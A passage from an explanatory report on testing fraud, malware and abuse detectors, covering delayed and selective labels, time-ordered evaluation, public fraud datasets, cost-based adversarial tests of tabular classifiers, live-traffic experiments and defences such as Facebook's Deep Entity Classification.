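|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and delayed, in two averaged models | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every label from the past week (ideal) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed, in one model | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

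The model trained only on investigators' cases had the worst AUC because it ranked ordinary payments poorly, but it found more fraudulent cards than the ideal model, which had the best AUC. Nearly all of the investigators' cases are suspicious, so a model trained on them learns to distinguish real fraud from payments that merely resemble it. A bank that chose its model by AUC would have picked one that found fewer fraudulent cards.

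Late labels also reduced the benefit of retraining. When the researchers increased the delay to 15 days, a model retrained every day on delayed labels found fraud on 24% of the cards checked, compared with 23% for a model they never updated and 38% for the averaged pair.

Investigators' cases are not a fair sample of all payments. One possible correction, which can also be used in reject inference, is to give more weight to the kinds of case that investigators rarely see. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the model trained only on investigators' cases, the model's precision on the top-ranked payments fell from 73% to 68% for 2014–15 and from 73% to 59% for 2013–14. Investigators are more likely to check payments that look risky, so the correction gave less weight to the most useful cases. The correction did work when the researchers selected payments at random from those above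 €500, a rule that did not depend on whether a payment was fraudulent.

The simulation replayed old records, so a fraud that no one had reported still counted as legitimate when the simulated investigators checked it. A real investigator might have uncovered it with a phone call.

Investigators could also use active learning, which here means checking some payments that the detector can't classify confidently, to learn more from each call. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought this impractical because each such call would replace a check on a riskier card. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless tested several ways of choosing the cases, in a system that also combined a model trained on investigators' cases with one trained on delayed labels. Random checks would be the cleanest way to estimate missed fraud, but at a base rate of 0.1%,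 a bank would have to call about 1,000 cardholders to find one fraud. Random approval is more practical for lenders because defaults are much more common than card fraud.

### Training on the future

Developers often split their records at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If the records cover several years, the model trains on some cases that are more recent than some of the test cases. Once in use, it can only have trained on cases older than the ones it scores.

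Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on two classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. First they divided all the apps at random into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Then they trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016. They also repeated both tests with 90% malicious apps, close to the mix in one earlier study. The table gives F1 scores:

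| Test | Linear classifier, 10% malicious | Random forest, 10% malicious | Linear classifier, 90% malicious | Random forest, 90% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random division | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Earlier apps for training, later ones for testing | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Malicious apps come in families of near-copies. Splitting the data at random usually puts some members of each family in the training set, so the classifier only has to recognise near-copies of them in the test set. In real use, it also has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

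When 90% of the apps in the test are malicious, the decline almost disappears. But a program that calls every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test, so scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are no evidence that the classifiers still worked.

Part of the decline could be due to less training data, since the classifiers were trained on one year of apps instead of nine-tenths of three years' worth. They also went two years without an update, whereas a bank may retrain every day. However, the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

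Card frauds can be related, like malware from the same family, because a thief may use one card several times. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore removed the card number from their features. Otherwise, a model could have learned that a particular card was stolen and got credit for detecting later frauds on it. In practice, the bank blocks a card as soon as it finds the first fraud.

A random split into training and test data inflates a model's score more when the data change more over time. In Roth's tests on datasets with dates, random splits raised the AUC by 0.023 on average where the data changed and by almost nothing where they did not. But a small change in AUC can accompany a large change in the precision of the top alerts, as the card-fraud experiment showed.

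Information can leak from the test in other ways. Roth found that choosing between model settings by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. Running the same model with ten random starting points and reporting the best result raised it by 0.045, although that effect disappeared in datasets with at least 5,000 cases. Using the test cases to put features on a common scale, a mistake textbooks often warn against, raised the AUC by no more than 0.005 in Roth's tests.

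### What the public fraud datasets can test

Most academic researchers studying card fraud can't avoid these problems by using better data, since banks rarely share their records. Many studies, including the FRAUD-RLA experiments, use the same public set of 284,807 European card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 are fraudulent. This set is a small part of the 2013–14 data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used. Customers and thieves have little time to change their habits in two days, so even a time-ordered test on these payments can reveal little about such changes.

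To protect privacy, the publishers mixed together all of the dataset's features except time and amount. Researchers therefore cannot build new features from a card's history or check whether the basis for a model's predictions makes sense. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) calls this the dataset's fundamental drawback.

The small number of frauds is another limitation. A test set with one-fifth of the data contains about 98 frauds. If a detector catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a new method that catches 84% may be no better.

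Many researchers add artificial frauds so that the two classes are equally large. A popular method, SMOTE, creates each new fraud by interpolating between two similar real ones. To balance the European data, it must create about 577 artificial frauds for each real one. Balancing is legitimate if the researchers set the test cases aside first. If they balance the data before dividing them, many of the test cases are artificial frauds that lie between frauds in the training data. The test is then also half fraud, which raises precision, as the first example showed.

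Hayat and Magnier list studies of the European data in which they found or suspected this mistake. They then made it deliberately with a simple neural network and got a recall of 99.9%. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), Kabane also found, in a controlled comparison on the same payments, that balancing the data before dividing it inflates the results.

Some entries in Hayat and Magnier's list rest on vague descriptions in the original papers, so the mistake may be less common than the list suggests. They are also wrong to consider an AUC of 1 incompatible with an F1 score of 0.92. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a model that ranks every fraud above every genuine payment can still have a mediocre F1 score if its threshold is too low.

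Jesus and colleagues created the Bank Account Fraud suite to give researchers more realistic data. It has six datasets, each with a million artificial applications to open an online bank account. The team added noise to a real bank's records, trained a generative model on them, and used it to produce new applications with 30 understandable features, such as income and whether the phone number is valid. The applications cover eight months, and the fraud rate ranges from 0.85% to 1.5%, with higher rates in the later months. The team trained models on the first six months, tested them on the last two, and compared their recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

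This design avoids several of the faults of the European data. The data still have selective labels, since the bank never learned the true class of applicants it had screened out. But it screened only on legal checks and basic conditions such as age and country, so Jesus and colleagues argue that the data cover the widest possible pool of applicants. They also suggest setting aside some data to choose the threshold, because a bank has to choose its threshold before it sees next month's applications, and one tuned on the test months will look better than it should.

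Two of the datasets change after the sixth month. In one, the researchers added two features that help identify fraud only during the training months, which imitates fraudsters who have learned to avoid detection. When they tried 100 models on every dataset, the best models on the basic data were not necessarily the best on the data that changed. A developer who tested only on stable data could therefore have picked the wrong model.

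The imitation is limited because the change is the same whichever classifier a researcher trains. Real fraudsters would respond differently to different classifiers, and a fixed set of records can't capture those differences. The data are also artificial, and Jesus and colleagues advise against using models trained on them in a real bank. Lunghi and colleagues see synthetic data generators, which let researchers control how quickly habits change, as a partial answer to banks' secrecy, but they still call for more real data.

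*Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022) collects existing public fraud datasets into a single benchmark. Testing a method on several of them makes it less likely that the method succeeds because of one dataset's quirks, but the benchmark still lacks the outcomes missing from the original datasets.

### How common the errors are

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers for ten kinds of error. The papers came from the four leading security conferences and were published over ten years. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third settled disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors, at least in part. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem. In 73%, the model used information it would not have had in practice, such as later cases. More than half used unsuitable performance measures. Only 22% of the errors were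 discussed in the papers.

The reviewers chose the 30 papers to illustrate a wide range of topics, including malware, online scams, abuse of social networks and bots in games, so the percentages are not estimates for fraud detection or for security research as a whole. But leading conferences had accepted these papers, so peer review had not removed the errors.

Arp and colleagues also tested the effect of unrepresentative data. They trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. When they took both kinds from Google's store instead, the recall of one detector fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google's store was one of the features this detector had relied on most to recognise harmless apps. The detector had partly learned where an app came from, much as some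 social bot detectors had learned how researchers collected the accounts.

The researchers asked 135 authors of the reviewed papers for their views, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the errors. They were less sure about remedies, and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that it is easy to keep a model from relying on information it would not have in real use.

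Similar problems persist in newer work. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines systems that look for attacks in records of what a computer's programs did. It warns that randomly dividing data into training and test sets still hides changes over time, and that some methods set their thresholds using scores from the whole test period, including scores for attacks that a working system would not yet have seen.

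## How can a model be tested against people who adapt?

Testing a classifier on past payments shows how well it catches frauds that thieves have already tried, but not how thieves would change those frauds to get past it. To estimate that before release, a developer has to try to evade the classifier as a thief would, within stated limits on what the thief knows, controls and can spend.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, made this into a general procedure. They call it a what-if analysis. The designer imagines an attack, alters the test data as the attacker would, and measures the classifier again. Combined with later work on costs and a check after release, it gives a test with six steps:

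1. Write the threat model.
2. Mark each feature by who controls it and what it costs to change.
3. Measure performance, without an attack, on data from after the training period.
4. Let an attacker who knows the defence search for the best changes within a budget.
5. Repeat with other budgets and plot performance against the budget.
6. After release, measure how long any gain over the old model lasts.

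The third step separates the effects of ordinary drift from the effects of the attack. If recall is 90% on the training period, 80% on later data and 50% on later data under attack, the attack accounts for 30 points of the drop and drift for the other 10.

### Who controls what, and at what price

In the threat model of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker may know the training data, the features, the type of model, its exact weights and any feedback the model gives. The attacker's capability covers which features they can change, in how many cases, and whether they can also tamper with the training data.

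In one experiment, an attacker planted traffic in the data from which an intrusion detector learned what normal network activity looks like. The designer had to choose between two settings of the same model. The setting that performed slightly better without an attack fell behind once about 1% of the training data came from the attacker, while the other's performance hardly changed until that share passed 30%. A bank that retrains on recent payments has a similar weakness, because frauds that nobody reports enter its training data as genuine payments.

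For the second step, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put a price on each change. These are some of their assumptions for online payments and home loans:

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Pay from a different type of device | $0.10 |
| Use a different email provider | $0.20 |
| Obtain a different type of payment card | $20 |
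| Apply for the loan at a different hour | $0.10 |
| Add a phone number to the application | $10 |
| Put a car in the applicant's name for a while | $100 |
| Forge a university degree | $1,000 |
| Move an outside credit score halfway to the maximum | $10,000 |

Some of the prices come from darknet markets, and others are guesses. The last row, which represents piggybacking on a stranger's account, is the least convincing. In the model, piggybacking would raise a score of 43 out of 100 by 28.5 points, whereas simulations by Avery and colleagues gave a rise of 12.7 points from the same score. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the model is not fully realistic.

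A defender who doesn't know exactly what a change costs an attacker can test the model with a low estimate, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays $5 for the change also withstands one who pays $10.

### Plotting performance against effort

Suppose two fraud detectors each catch 90 of 100 frauds. The caught frauds score up to 10 points above the threshold, with nine frauds in each one-point band. Detector A relies on four features that the thief can change, worth 5, 3, 1 and 1 points. Detector B relies on ten such features, worth one point each. A thief who knows this changes the most valuable features first:

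| Features the thief may change | Frauds A catches | Frauds B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 45 | 81 |
| 2 | 18 | 72 |
| 3 | 9 | 63 |
| 4 | 0 | 54 |

Each column of results, plotted on a graph, is a security evaluation curve. An ordinary test measures only the first row, where the detectors look equally good. The remaining rows show how quickly each detector fails as the attacker makes more effort.

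Where possible, the horizontal axis should show money spent rather than the number of features changed, because counting features treats every change as equally hard. If A's features cost $20 each to change and B's cost $1 each, a thief with $10 to spend can get every fraud past B, while A still catches 90.

Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for eight spam filters, combining two kinds of linear classifier with four vocabulary sizes. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 to arrive. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. Under attack, they declined at very different rates, and all of them failed completely once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words. One filter, a logistic regression with 20,000 words,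 clearly did best at every level of effort, but the test without an attack gave no reason to prefer it.

The researchers also showed that an impostor can get past a system that combines several kinds of evidence by faking only one of them, contrary to common belief. Their system compared a fingerprint and a face with stored records, and at the chosen threshold it accepted one impostor in 1,000. It accepted about 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Real copies would be less than perfect, so these figures are pessimistic. The researchers simulated the copies by replacing the impostor's matching score with a genuine one, so they didn't need to make fake fingers. A bank could test its device check the same way, for example, by giving every fraud in the test set the score of the victim's own phone.

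### Why image distances fail on tables

Most methods for attacking classifiers come from image research, which usually limits the attacker's changes by a mathematical distance. The attacker may change each pixel by a small amount, or all the pixels by a small total. This limit is reasonable when every feature is the brightness of a pixel.

A payment record mixes amounts, categories, dates and counts, so no natural scale measures the size of every change. Kireev and colleagues ask, for example, whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, and whether going from $200 to $201 is. Even with such a scale, a fraudster would gain more by raising a payment from $200 to $2,000 than by making a small change, provided the classifier doesn't flag the larger payment. Distances are also usually the same in both directions, even when one direction takes much more time or money.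 A borrower can run up a card balance in an afternoon but may need months to pay it off.

Features in a table also depend on one another. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly payment of $332.14. If the applicant asks for $9,000 instead, the payment must fall to $298.93. An attack designed for images, which adjusts each number separately, would probably produce a loan with the wrong payment, and a simple check would reject it before it reached the model. Such an attack can make categories invalid even more easily. A table typically stores a category as a series of 0s with a single 1, and in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an image attack on network traffic records put values as high as 247,739 in those positions. A version of the attack that followed the data's rules produced valid records and took little extra time.

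A test that uses image distances can therefore count impossible attacks as dangerous and miss drastic but easy changes that a real attacker would make.

### Attacks with a price limit

Kireev and colleagues replaced distance with the total price of the changes. Their search starts from a flagged case and calculates how much each possible change would lower the score per dollar. It makes the best change and repeats until the case passes or the money runs out.

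Say a payment has a fraud score of 0.80 and passes below 0.50. A new email address lowers the score by 0.10 for $0.20, a different device by 0.04 for $0.10, and a different card type by 0.25 for $20. The search applies these changes in that order and reaches 0.41 at a total cost of $20.30. The payment would have passed without the device change, which would have saved ten cents. In the experiments, the extra cost was usually small. The median attack cost no more than the cheapest one found by exhaustive search, although a few cost over 100 times the minimum.

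The researchers tried two kinds of limit. Under the first, the attacker can spend the same fixed sum on every case. Under the second, the attacker spends no more than the case is worth. They took a payment to be worth its amount, and a Twitter bot to be worth a dollar per follower. These are the success rates, averaged over a linear classifier, XGBoost and a neural network called TabNet:

| Limit on spending | Online payments | Twitter bots |
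|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed budget | 45% ($10) | 80% ($1,000) |
| Higher fixed budget | 57% ($30) | 85% ($10,000) |
| No more than the case is worth | 56% | 22% |

For payments, the second kind of limit made almost no difference, because a full disguise cost about $20 and most payments were evidently worth more than that. For Twitter bots it made a large one. Four out of five bots could evade detection for $1,000, but few had enough followers to justify the expense. A dollar per follower is an arbitrary price, so the 22% is only an illustration. (For payments, the paper also reports 68% with an unlimited budget, which is hard to explain, since $30 already buys every change the attacker could make.)

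A successful attack on the payment models earned about $10 to $125 on average, depending on the model, but these averages leave out failed attempts. TabNet did worst, and the attacker could disguise nearly every payment TabNet had caught. Unlike a card thief, the simulated attacker could submit any number of trial payments, see the exact score of each, and pay only for the final one.

Kireev and colleagues also suggest comparing a protected model with two others, the ordinary model and one that ignores every feature the attacker can change. This attacker can't fool the second model at all. On home loans, leaving out those features cut accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on payments, and only from 77.5% to 77.3% on Twitter bots. A protected model isn't worth using if it is less accurate than the model without those features, which is also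 safer.

### What the benchmarks have found

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 models on five tasks, including credit scoring and the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Its attack first follows the model's gradient, which shows which small change to each feature would move the score fastest. If that fails, a genetic algorithm generates many altered records and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model, stay near the original and break the fewest rules. Any record that still breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

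The table gives the results for five types of neural network with no special protection. Only loans that defaulted and connections that belonged to a botnet were open to attack, so the percentages amount to recall:

| Neural network | Bad loans: no attack | Bad loans: under attack | Botnets: no attack | Botnets: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
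| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 96.0% | 0.0% |

On the loan task, the five networks score within about three points of each other in the ordinary test, and STG scores lowest. Under attack, STG is the only one that still catches a useful share of bad loans. STG learns to ignore some features, which may have left the attacker fewer to exploit. On a third task, detecting malicious software, no network lost more than two points under attack, so vulnerability also depends heavily on the task.

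Testing a model at only one budget, or limit on how much an attacker can change an example, can also be misleading. One version of TabNet, trained on disguised examples, caught 91.8% of phishing addresses at the benchmark's standard budget. When Simonetto and colleagues allowed ten times as much change, it caught none, while another version, trained on additional artificial data, still caught over 40%.

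The budgets in TabularBench, however, are mathematical distances rather than dollars, and the tests cover only neural networks, while banks often use models built from decision trees. Zeng and colleagues included XGBoost, which builds models of that kind, in a benchmark that compared attacks with and without realistic limits on the attacker. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. For a neural network that screened online payments, an attack without the limits cut this measure from 0.43 to 0.08, while an attack with them cut it only to 0.41. For a loan model, it fell from 0.31 to 0.11 with or without the limits. The unrestricted test greatly exaggerated the danger for the payments model but was about right for the loan model, and a developer would have had to run both tests to find this out.

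Discarding the impossible records also reversed the model rankings under another unrestricted attack on the online payments. Before that, the neural network held up best and XGBoost worst. Zeng and colleagues also limited the attacker's changes by distance rather than money, and they split their data at random rather than by date, so they didn't test the attack together with drift.

Other recent work has similar gaps. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the two attack methods used in TabularBench to a newer type of model, which learns from many tables before it sees the one in question. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests four attacks on peer-to-peer loans and repeats the tests on a second lender's data. The paper describes these attacks as stylised because they don't fully reflect what borrowers can feasibly change, what they stand to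 gain, or what a lender would verify. A public test on credit data that included all three factors and preserved the order of events would be a considerable advance.

### Does the attack still pay?

A thief who gains $200 from each successful payment, spends $15 on every attempt and succeeds 30% of the time can expect to make 0.30 × $200 − $15 = $45 per attempt. In general:

expected profit = success rate × gain per success − cost per attempt.

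| Success rate | Recall against this attack | Gain per success | Cost per attempt | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | $200 | $15 | $45 |
| 10% | 90% | $200 | $15 | $5 |
| 10% | 90% | $200 | $25 | −$5 |
| 30% | 70% | $50 | $15 | $0 |

A better model might raise the bank's recall from 70% in the first row to 90% in the second, but the attack would still be profitable. A thief who can automate the attempts could make up for the smaller profit per attempt by making nine times as many. In the third row, recall is also 90%, but each attempt costs $10 more, perhaps because stolen cards have become scarcer, so the thief loses money. In the last row, recall is only 70%, but a limit on the size of unfamiliar purchases has eliminated the profit. Ranking the banks by recall alone would put this one below the one in the second row.

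An attack breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the gain. For a gain of $200, that rate is 7.5% if an attempt costs $15 and 12.5% if it costs $25. A bank can mark this point on its security curve and should move it whenever prices change. If a new tool cuts the cost of an attempt from $25 to $15, an attack with a 10% success rate becomes profitable even though the model is as good as before.

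The thief's profit differs from the bank's loss. In the second row, the thief earns $5 per attempt while the bank or its customer loses $20. A profit just above zero also doesn't mean that thieves will come, since they may earn more elsewhere. The calculation is most useful for comparing defences. Kireev and colleagues found that training a home-loan model against attackers with a fixed budget could even raise the average profit of attackers who set their spending according to the size of the loan. Someone measuring only overall recall could have missed this increase.

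### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from industry and universities, objected to much of this research in a 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They could not identify a single attacker who had used gradients to build a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) attributes to them the point that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries.

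*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and reaches a similar conclusion. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real criminal wanted. This fits the evidence on card fraud, where documented cases of criminals probing a particular model are rare.

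The objection is a good reason not to treat 0.0% recall in a benchmark as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to run the test. Gradients only speed up the attacker's search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead make random changes and keep the best ones. Kireev and colleagues' attack used the model's scores and no gradients, and it beat a gradient attack on both success rate and cost.

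Testing the worst case also gives an upper limit on the loss. Suppose the best possible attacker, who knows the whole model, spends $25 per attempt, succeeds 10% of the time and loses money. A less informed thief with the same costs and the same control over the features can't do better, so the bank can work on other problems. If the best attacker would make a profit, the bank still has to find out whether ordinary thieves could do nearly as well. It can repeat the test with an attacker who knows less, such as one who imitates genuine payments or learns only from refusals.

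This argument requires testing against the *best possible* attacker, but most tests use only a good one. If a search finds no way past the model, it may have missed one. Ruling that out takes either an exhaustive search, which is feasible when only a few features can change, or a mathematical proof. The argument also fails if the threat model is wrong. For example, a proof that nobody can evade a detector by changing the device and email address doesn't cover a thief who talks the customer into making the payment.

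### Tests on live traffic

Simulations can't establish how real people will respond, or how soon. Companies can learn more by experimenting on live traffic, but customers bear some of the risk.

A bank can let through a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse, much as a lender can approve a few random applicants it would normally turn down. Suppose its model flags 10,000 payments a week and the bank lets a random 100 of them through. If 40 of those are fraudulent, then roughly 4,000 of the 10,000 were, give or take about 1,000. At $200 each, the 40 frauds cost $8,000. If the share of fraud in this sample falls over the following months while customers report more fraud among payments the model didn't flag, thieves have probably changed their methods, and honest customers make up more of the refusals.

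The bank can save money by releasing the riskiest payments less often, as long as it records the probability it used. A payment released with a probability of 1 in 1,000 stands for 1,000 refused payments. One fraud more or less among such payments then shifts the estimate by 1,000, which makes the result much noisier.

The victims haven't agreed to take part in the experiment. At a minimum, the bank should cap the amounts, refund the cardholder at once and exclude transfers it can't reverse. Someone who is about to send their savings to a swindler shouldn't be part of a random sample. Lenders face a different problem, because the experiment can harm the applicants it samples. An applicant who gets a loan only because of the experiment, and can't repay it, is left with the debt and a damaged credit record.

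A bank can release a new model in stages, first using it on a random 10% of cards and comparing fraud losses with those on the other 90%. It should assign whole cards rather than single payments, because a thief whose payment is blocked could otherwise try the same card again and be scored by the old model.

The early results may overstate the new model's benefit. Thieves who fail on cards in the trial group can move to other cards, so losses in the trial group fall partly because the fraud has moved elsewhere. Thieves also have little reason to study the new model while it covers only a tenth of the cards. Both effects weaken as the bank extends the model to 50% and then to all its cards, so the bank should check at each stage whether the gain is shrinking.

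To find out how long the gain from a new model lasts, the bank can leave a small random group, say 2% of cards, on the old model. Suppose that in the first week it loses $8 per $10,000 of spending on those cards and $5 on the rest, and that ten weeks later it loses $8 and $7. The gain has fallen from $3 to $1, which gives the bank an idea of how often it needs a new model. The comparison is imperfect because by then thieves have adapted to the model that protects 98% of the cards, and their new methods may work better or worse against the old one. The customers in the small group also have protection the bank believes is worse, which is a reason to keep the group small and cover their losses.

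A company can also hire testers to attack its model, give them its own cards or accounts, and pay them for each success minus their costs, so that they look for profitable attacks rather than clever ones. The testers can start with what an outsider would know and get more information later, which shows how much the defence depends on secrecy. Earlier examples include the purchased bot traffic on Venugopalan and colleagues' honey site and the paid participants in Kenya.

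Testers can attack a model without involving customers, but they may be less skilled or less patient than criminals, and even many failed attempts don't prove that an attack is unprofitable. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. With a gain of $200 per success and a cost of $5 per attempt, that would give an average profit of $1 per attempt, which is enough for someone with software that makes thousands of attempts. To protect outsiders, the company also needs the consent of any shop whose checkout the testers use, and should keep their notes confidential because a good report on a weakness also shows criminals how to exploit it. Buying attacks from the people who sell them to criminals makes the test more realistic, but it also helps fund those sellers.

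## Which defences keep working after adversaries respond?

A defence that does well in a test may fail once attackers respond to it. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens at Facebook. An attacker finds a way to abuse the site, Facebook adjusts its detectors, and the attacker tries other methods until one works or it is no longer worth trying. A defence keeps working if the attacker gives up, or at least if each new way around it takes more time or money than the last.

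### Faster retraining

Retraining shortens the time a new trick works, but it makes the trick no harder or more expensive for the thief to use. Suppose customers take two weeks on average to report a new kind of fraud. If the bank retrains every 30 days, the next retraining comes an average of 15 days after the report, so the trick works for about 29 days. With daily retraining it works for about 14 or 15 days, and hourly retraining would hardly reduce that because the bank still has to wait for the reports.

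Daily retraining would take away half the productive time of a thief who needs a month to find each new trick, but would barely affect one who needs an afternoon. Before 2021, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call repeated retraining a weak solution because attackers can adapt quickly and each round requires many new labelled cases. A simulation by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues supports them, since daily retraining achieved little when the labels arrived late. A bank may therefore gain more from faster labels than from more frequent training.

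Retraining also lets attackers plant misleading cases in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik describe "boiling frog" attacks, which do this in steps too small to notice. A large random sample offers some protection. Xu and colleagues trained on less than 2% of Facebook's accounts, so an attacker would have needed thousands of accounts to get even a few into the sample.

### Features that are costly to fake

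Xu and colleagues built Deep Entity Classification (DEC) to find abusive accounts that had got past Facebook's other detectors. An account's owner can easily change its direct features, such as the stated age or whether the posts contain links. DEC ignores these and uses "deep features", which summarise the people and things connected to the account. Examples are the average age of its friends' accounts, the number of friend requests those friends have sent, and the other accounts registered from the same network address. A spammer who sends fewer friend requests can't make all their friends do the same.

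DEC typically looks two steps away, for instance at friends of friends. It computes each feature from at most 50 neighbours, picking them at random if there are more. It summarises the neighbours' properties using averages, percentiles and similar statistics, which produces over 20,000 features for each account.

Xu and colleagues had good reason to ignore direct features, even though doing so gives up some information. In an experimental spam detector, whether a user had posted a link became the dominant feature, and the model flagged almost everyone who had. A spammer who discovered this could have put the web address in a picture instead.

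With so many features, the model needed more labelled accounts than Facebook's specialists could provide. They had labelled 240,000. User reports, simple rules and known attacks supplied over 30 million rougher labels. When the specialists checked a sample of these, 90% to 95% were right. Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on the rough labels to condense the features into 32 numbers, then trained decision trees on those numbers using the specialists' labels.

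In an offline test, DEC caught 50% of the abusive accounts at 95% precision, compared with 22% for a neural network trained only on the rough labels. A model that used direct features never reached 95% precision. But half of the test accounts were abusive, and at the same threshold, precision would be only about 50% on a site where 5% of accounts are abusive. Specialists who checked a sample of the accounts DEC flagged on the live site agreed with at least 97% of its decisions, so Facebook must have used a stricter threshold there.

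Over one month on the live site, an average of 3.8% of accounts were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without DEC, so DEC reduced it by an estimated 27%. These figures cover every kind of abusive account, including hijacked real accounts, so they do not measure the effect on fake accounts alone. The 5.2% estimate adds the accounts DEC removed to those still on the site. It may be too high, because some of the removed accounts were probably replacements for others DEC had already removed.

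DEC's precision and recall were stable throughout the month. In more than two years of running DEC, Facebook had received no reports of attackers adapting to it. This is unusually good evidence of a lasting defence, but it is five years old and comes from the company itself. A month of measurements would not reveal slow adaptation, and successful adaptation may go unreported. DEC also used a lot of computing power, 0.7% of Facebook's total, but removing abusive accounts saved more than that.

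Attackers could respond by creating a large group of fake accounts that befriend one another. Xu and colleagues argue that an isolated group would look suspicious, while one with links to real people would have features the attacker does not control. *SocialWatch*, an older system for finding attackers' accounts, also relied on connections because they are hard to mimic. The argument may be weaker now that language models can run whole networks of plausible accounts, as the simulations in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* suggested.

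Attackers may find it easier to take over somebody else's history than to fake one. A hijacked account has real friends and years of ordinary activity. DEC rechecked accounts less often the longer they had been active, which could help an attacker who hijacked or bought an old one. Paying to be added to a stranger's credit card account exploits the same weakness in credit scores.

### Training on simulated attacks

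Developers can add disguised frauds to the training data before any thief has tried them. According to Li and Vorobeychik, doing this once adds little protection. Suppose a fraud model relies on the customer's device and email address. After the developer retrains it on simulated frauds in which the thief changes devices, the model relies more on the email address, so the next thief changes that instead.

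Li and Vorobeychik therefore repeat the process. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the best response to the current model, and the developer adds the new disguises to the training data and retrains. The process ends when the attacker produces no new disguises. By then, the model should rely mainly on features the attacker can't easily change. They prove that if the process converges, it minimises an upper limit on the loss this attacker can cause. In tests on spam and handwritten digits, their method did nearly as well as one that calculates the best linear classifier directly, and it could handle much larger problems.

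The guarantee applies only to the simulated attacker, so a real attacker can respond with something the developer did not simulate. This is why one protected model in TabularBench did well at the standard budget but failed completely at a larger one, and why Kireev and colleagues' training against one kind of attacker could help attackers of another kind.

### Delayed enforcement

If a platform removes an account a minute after it posts spam, the owner can guess why. If the platform waits several days, the owner has to work out which of many actions led to the removal, and may meanwhile have created more accounts that can be detected the same way.

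Delaying removal lets the abuse continue longer. Suppose a platform's rule detects 1,000 new spam accounts a day, each of which would otherwise send 100 messages a day for ten days. Removing them immediately prevents a million messages for each day the rule works, or 10 million if spammers work out the rule after ten days. With a three-day delay, each removal prevents 700 messages instead of 1,000, so the rule has to last more than 14 days to prevent as many.

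Facebook delays action on some accounts to measure how well its detectors work. Xu and colleagues describe a "holdout group", a random sample of accounts that the model expects to be abusive. Facebook acts on them only after the abuse happens, which shows how often the model was right. It doesn't do this for every kind of abuse because waiting can cause harm. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the delay also made attackers slower to adapt.

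Attackers can respond to delays by running many accounts that behave differently and waiting to see which survive. They still learn which behaviour gets caught, but it takes longer and they lose more accounts. Delay works poorly against card fraud because the thief already has the goods or the money by the time the bank acts.

### Random decisions

A thief who has worked out a fixed rule knows exactly which payments will pass. If the bank decides partly at random, even a thief who knows the probabilities can't be sure that a payment will pass.

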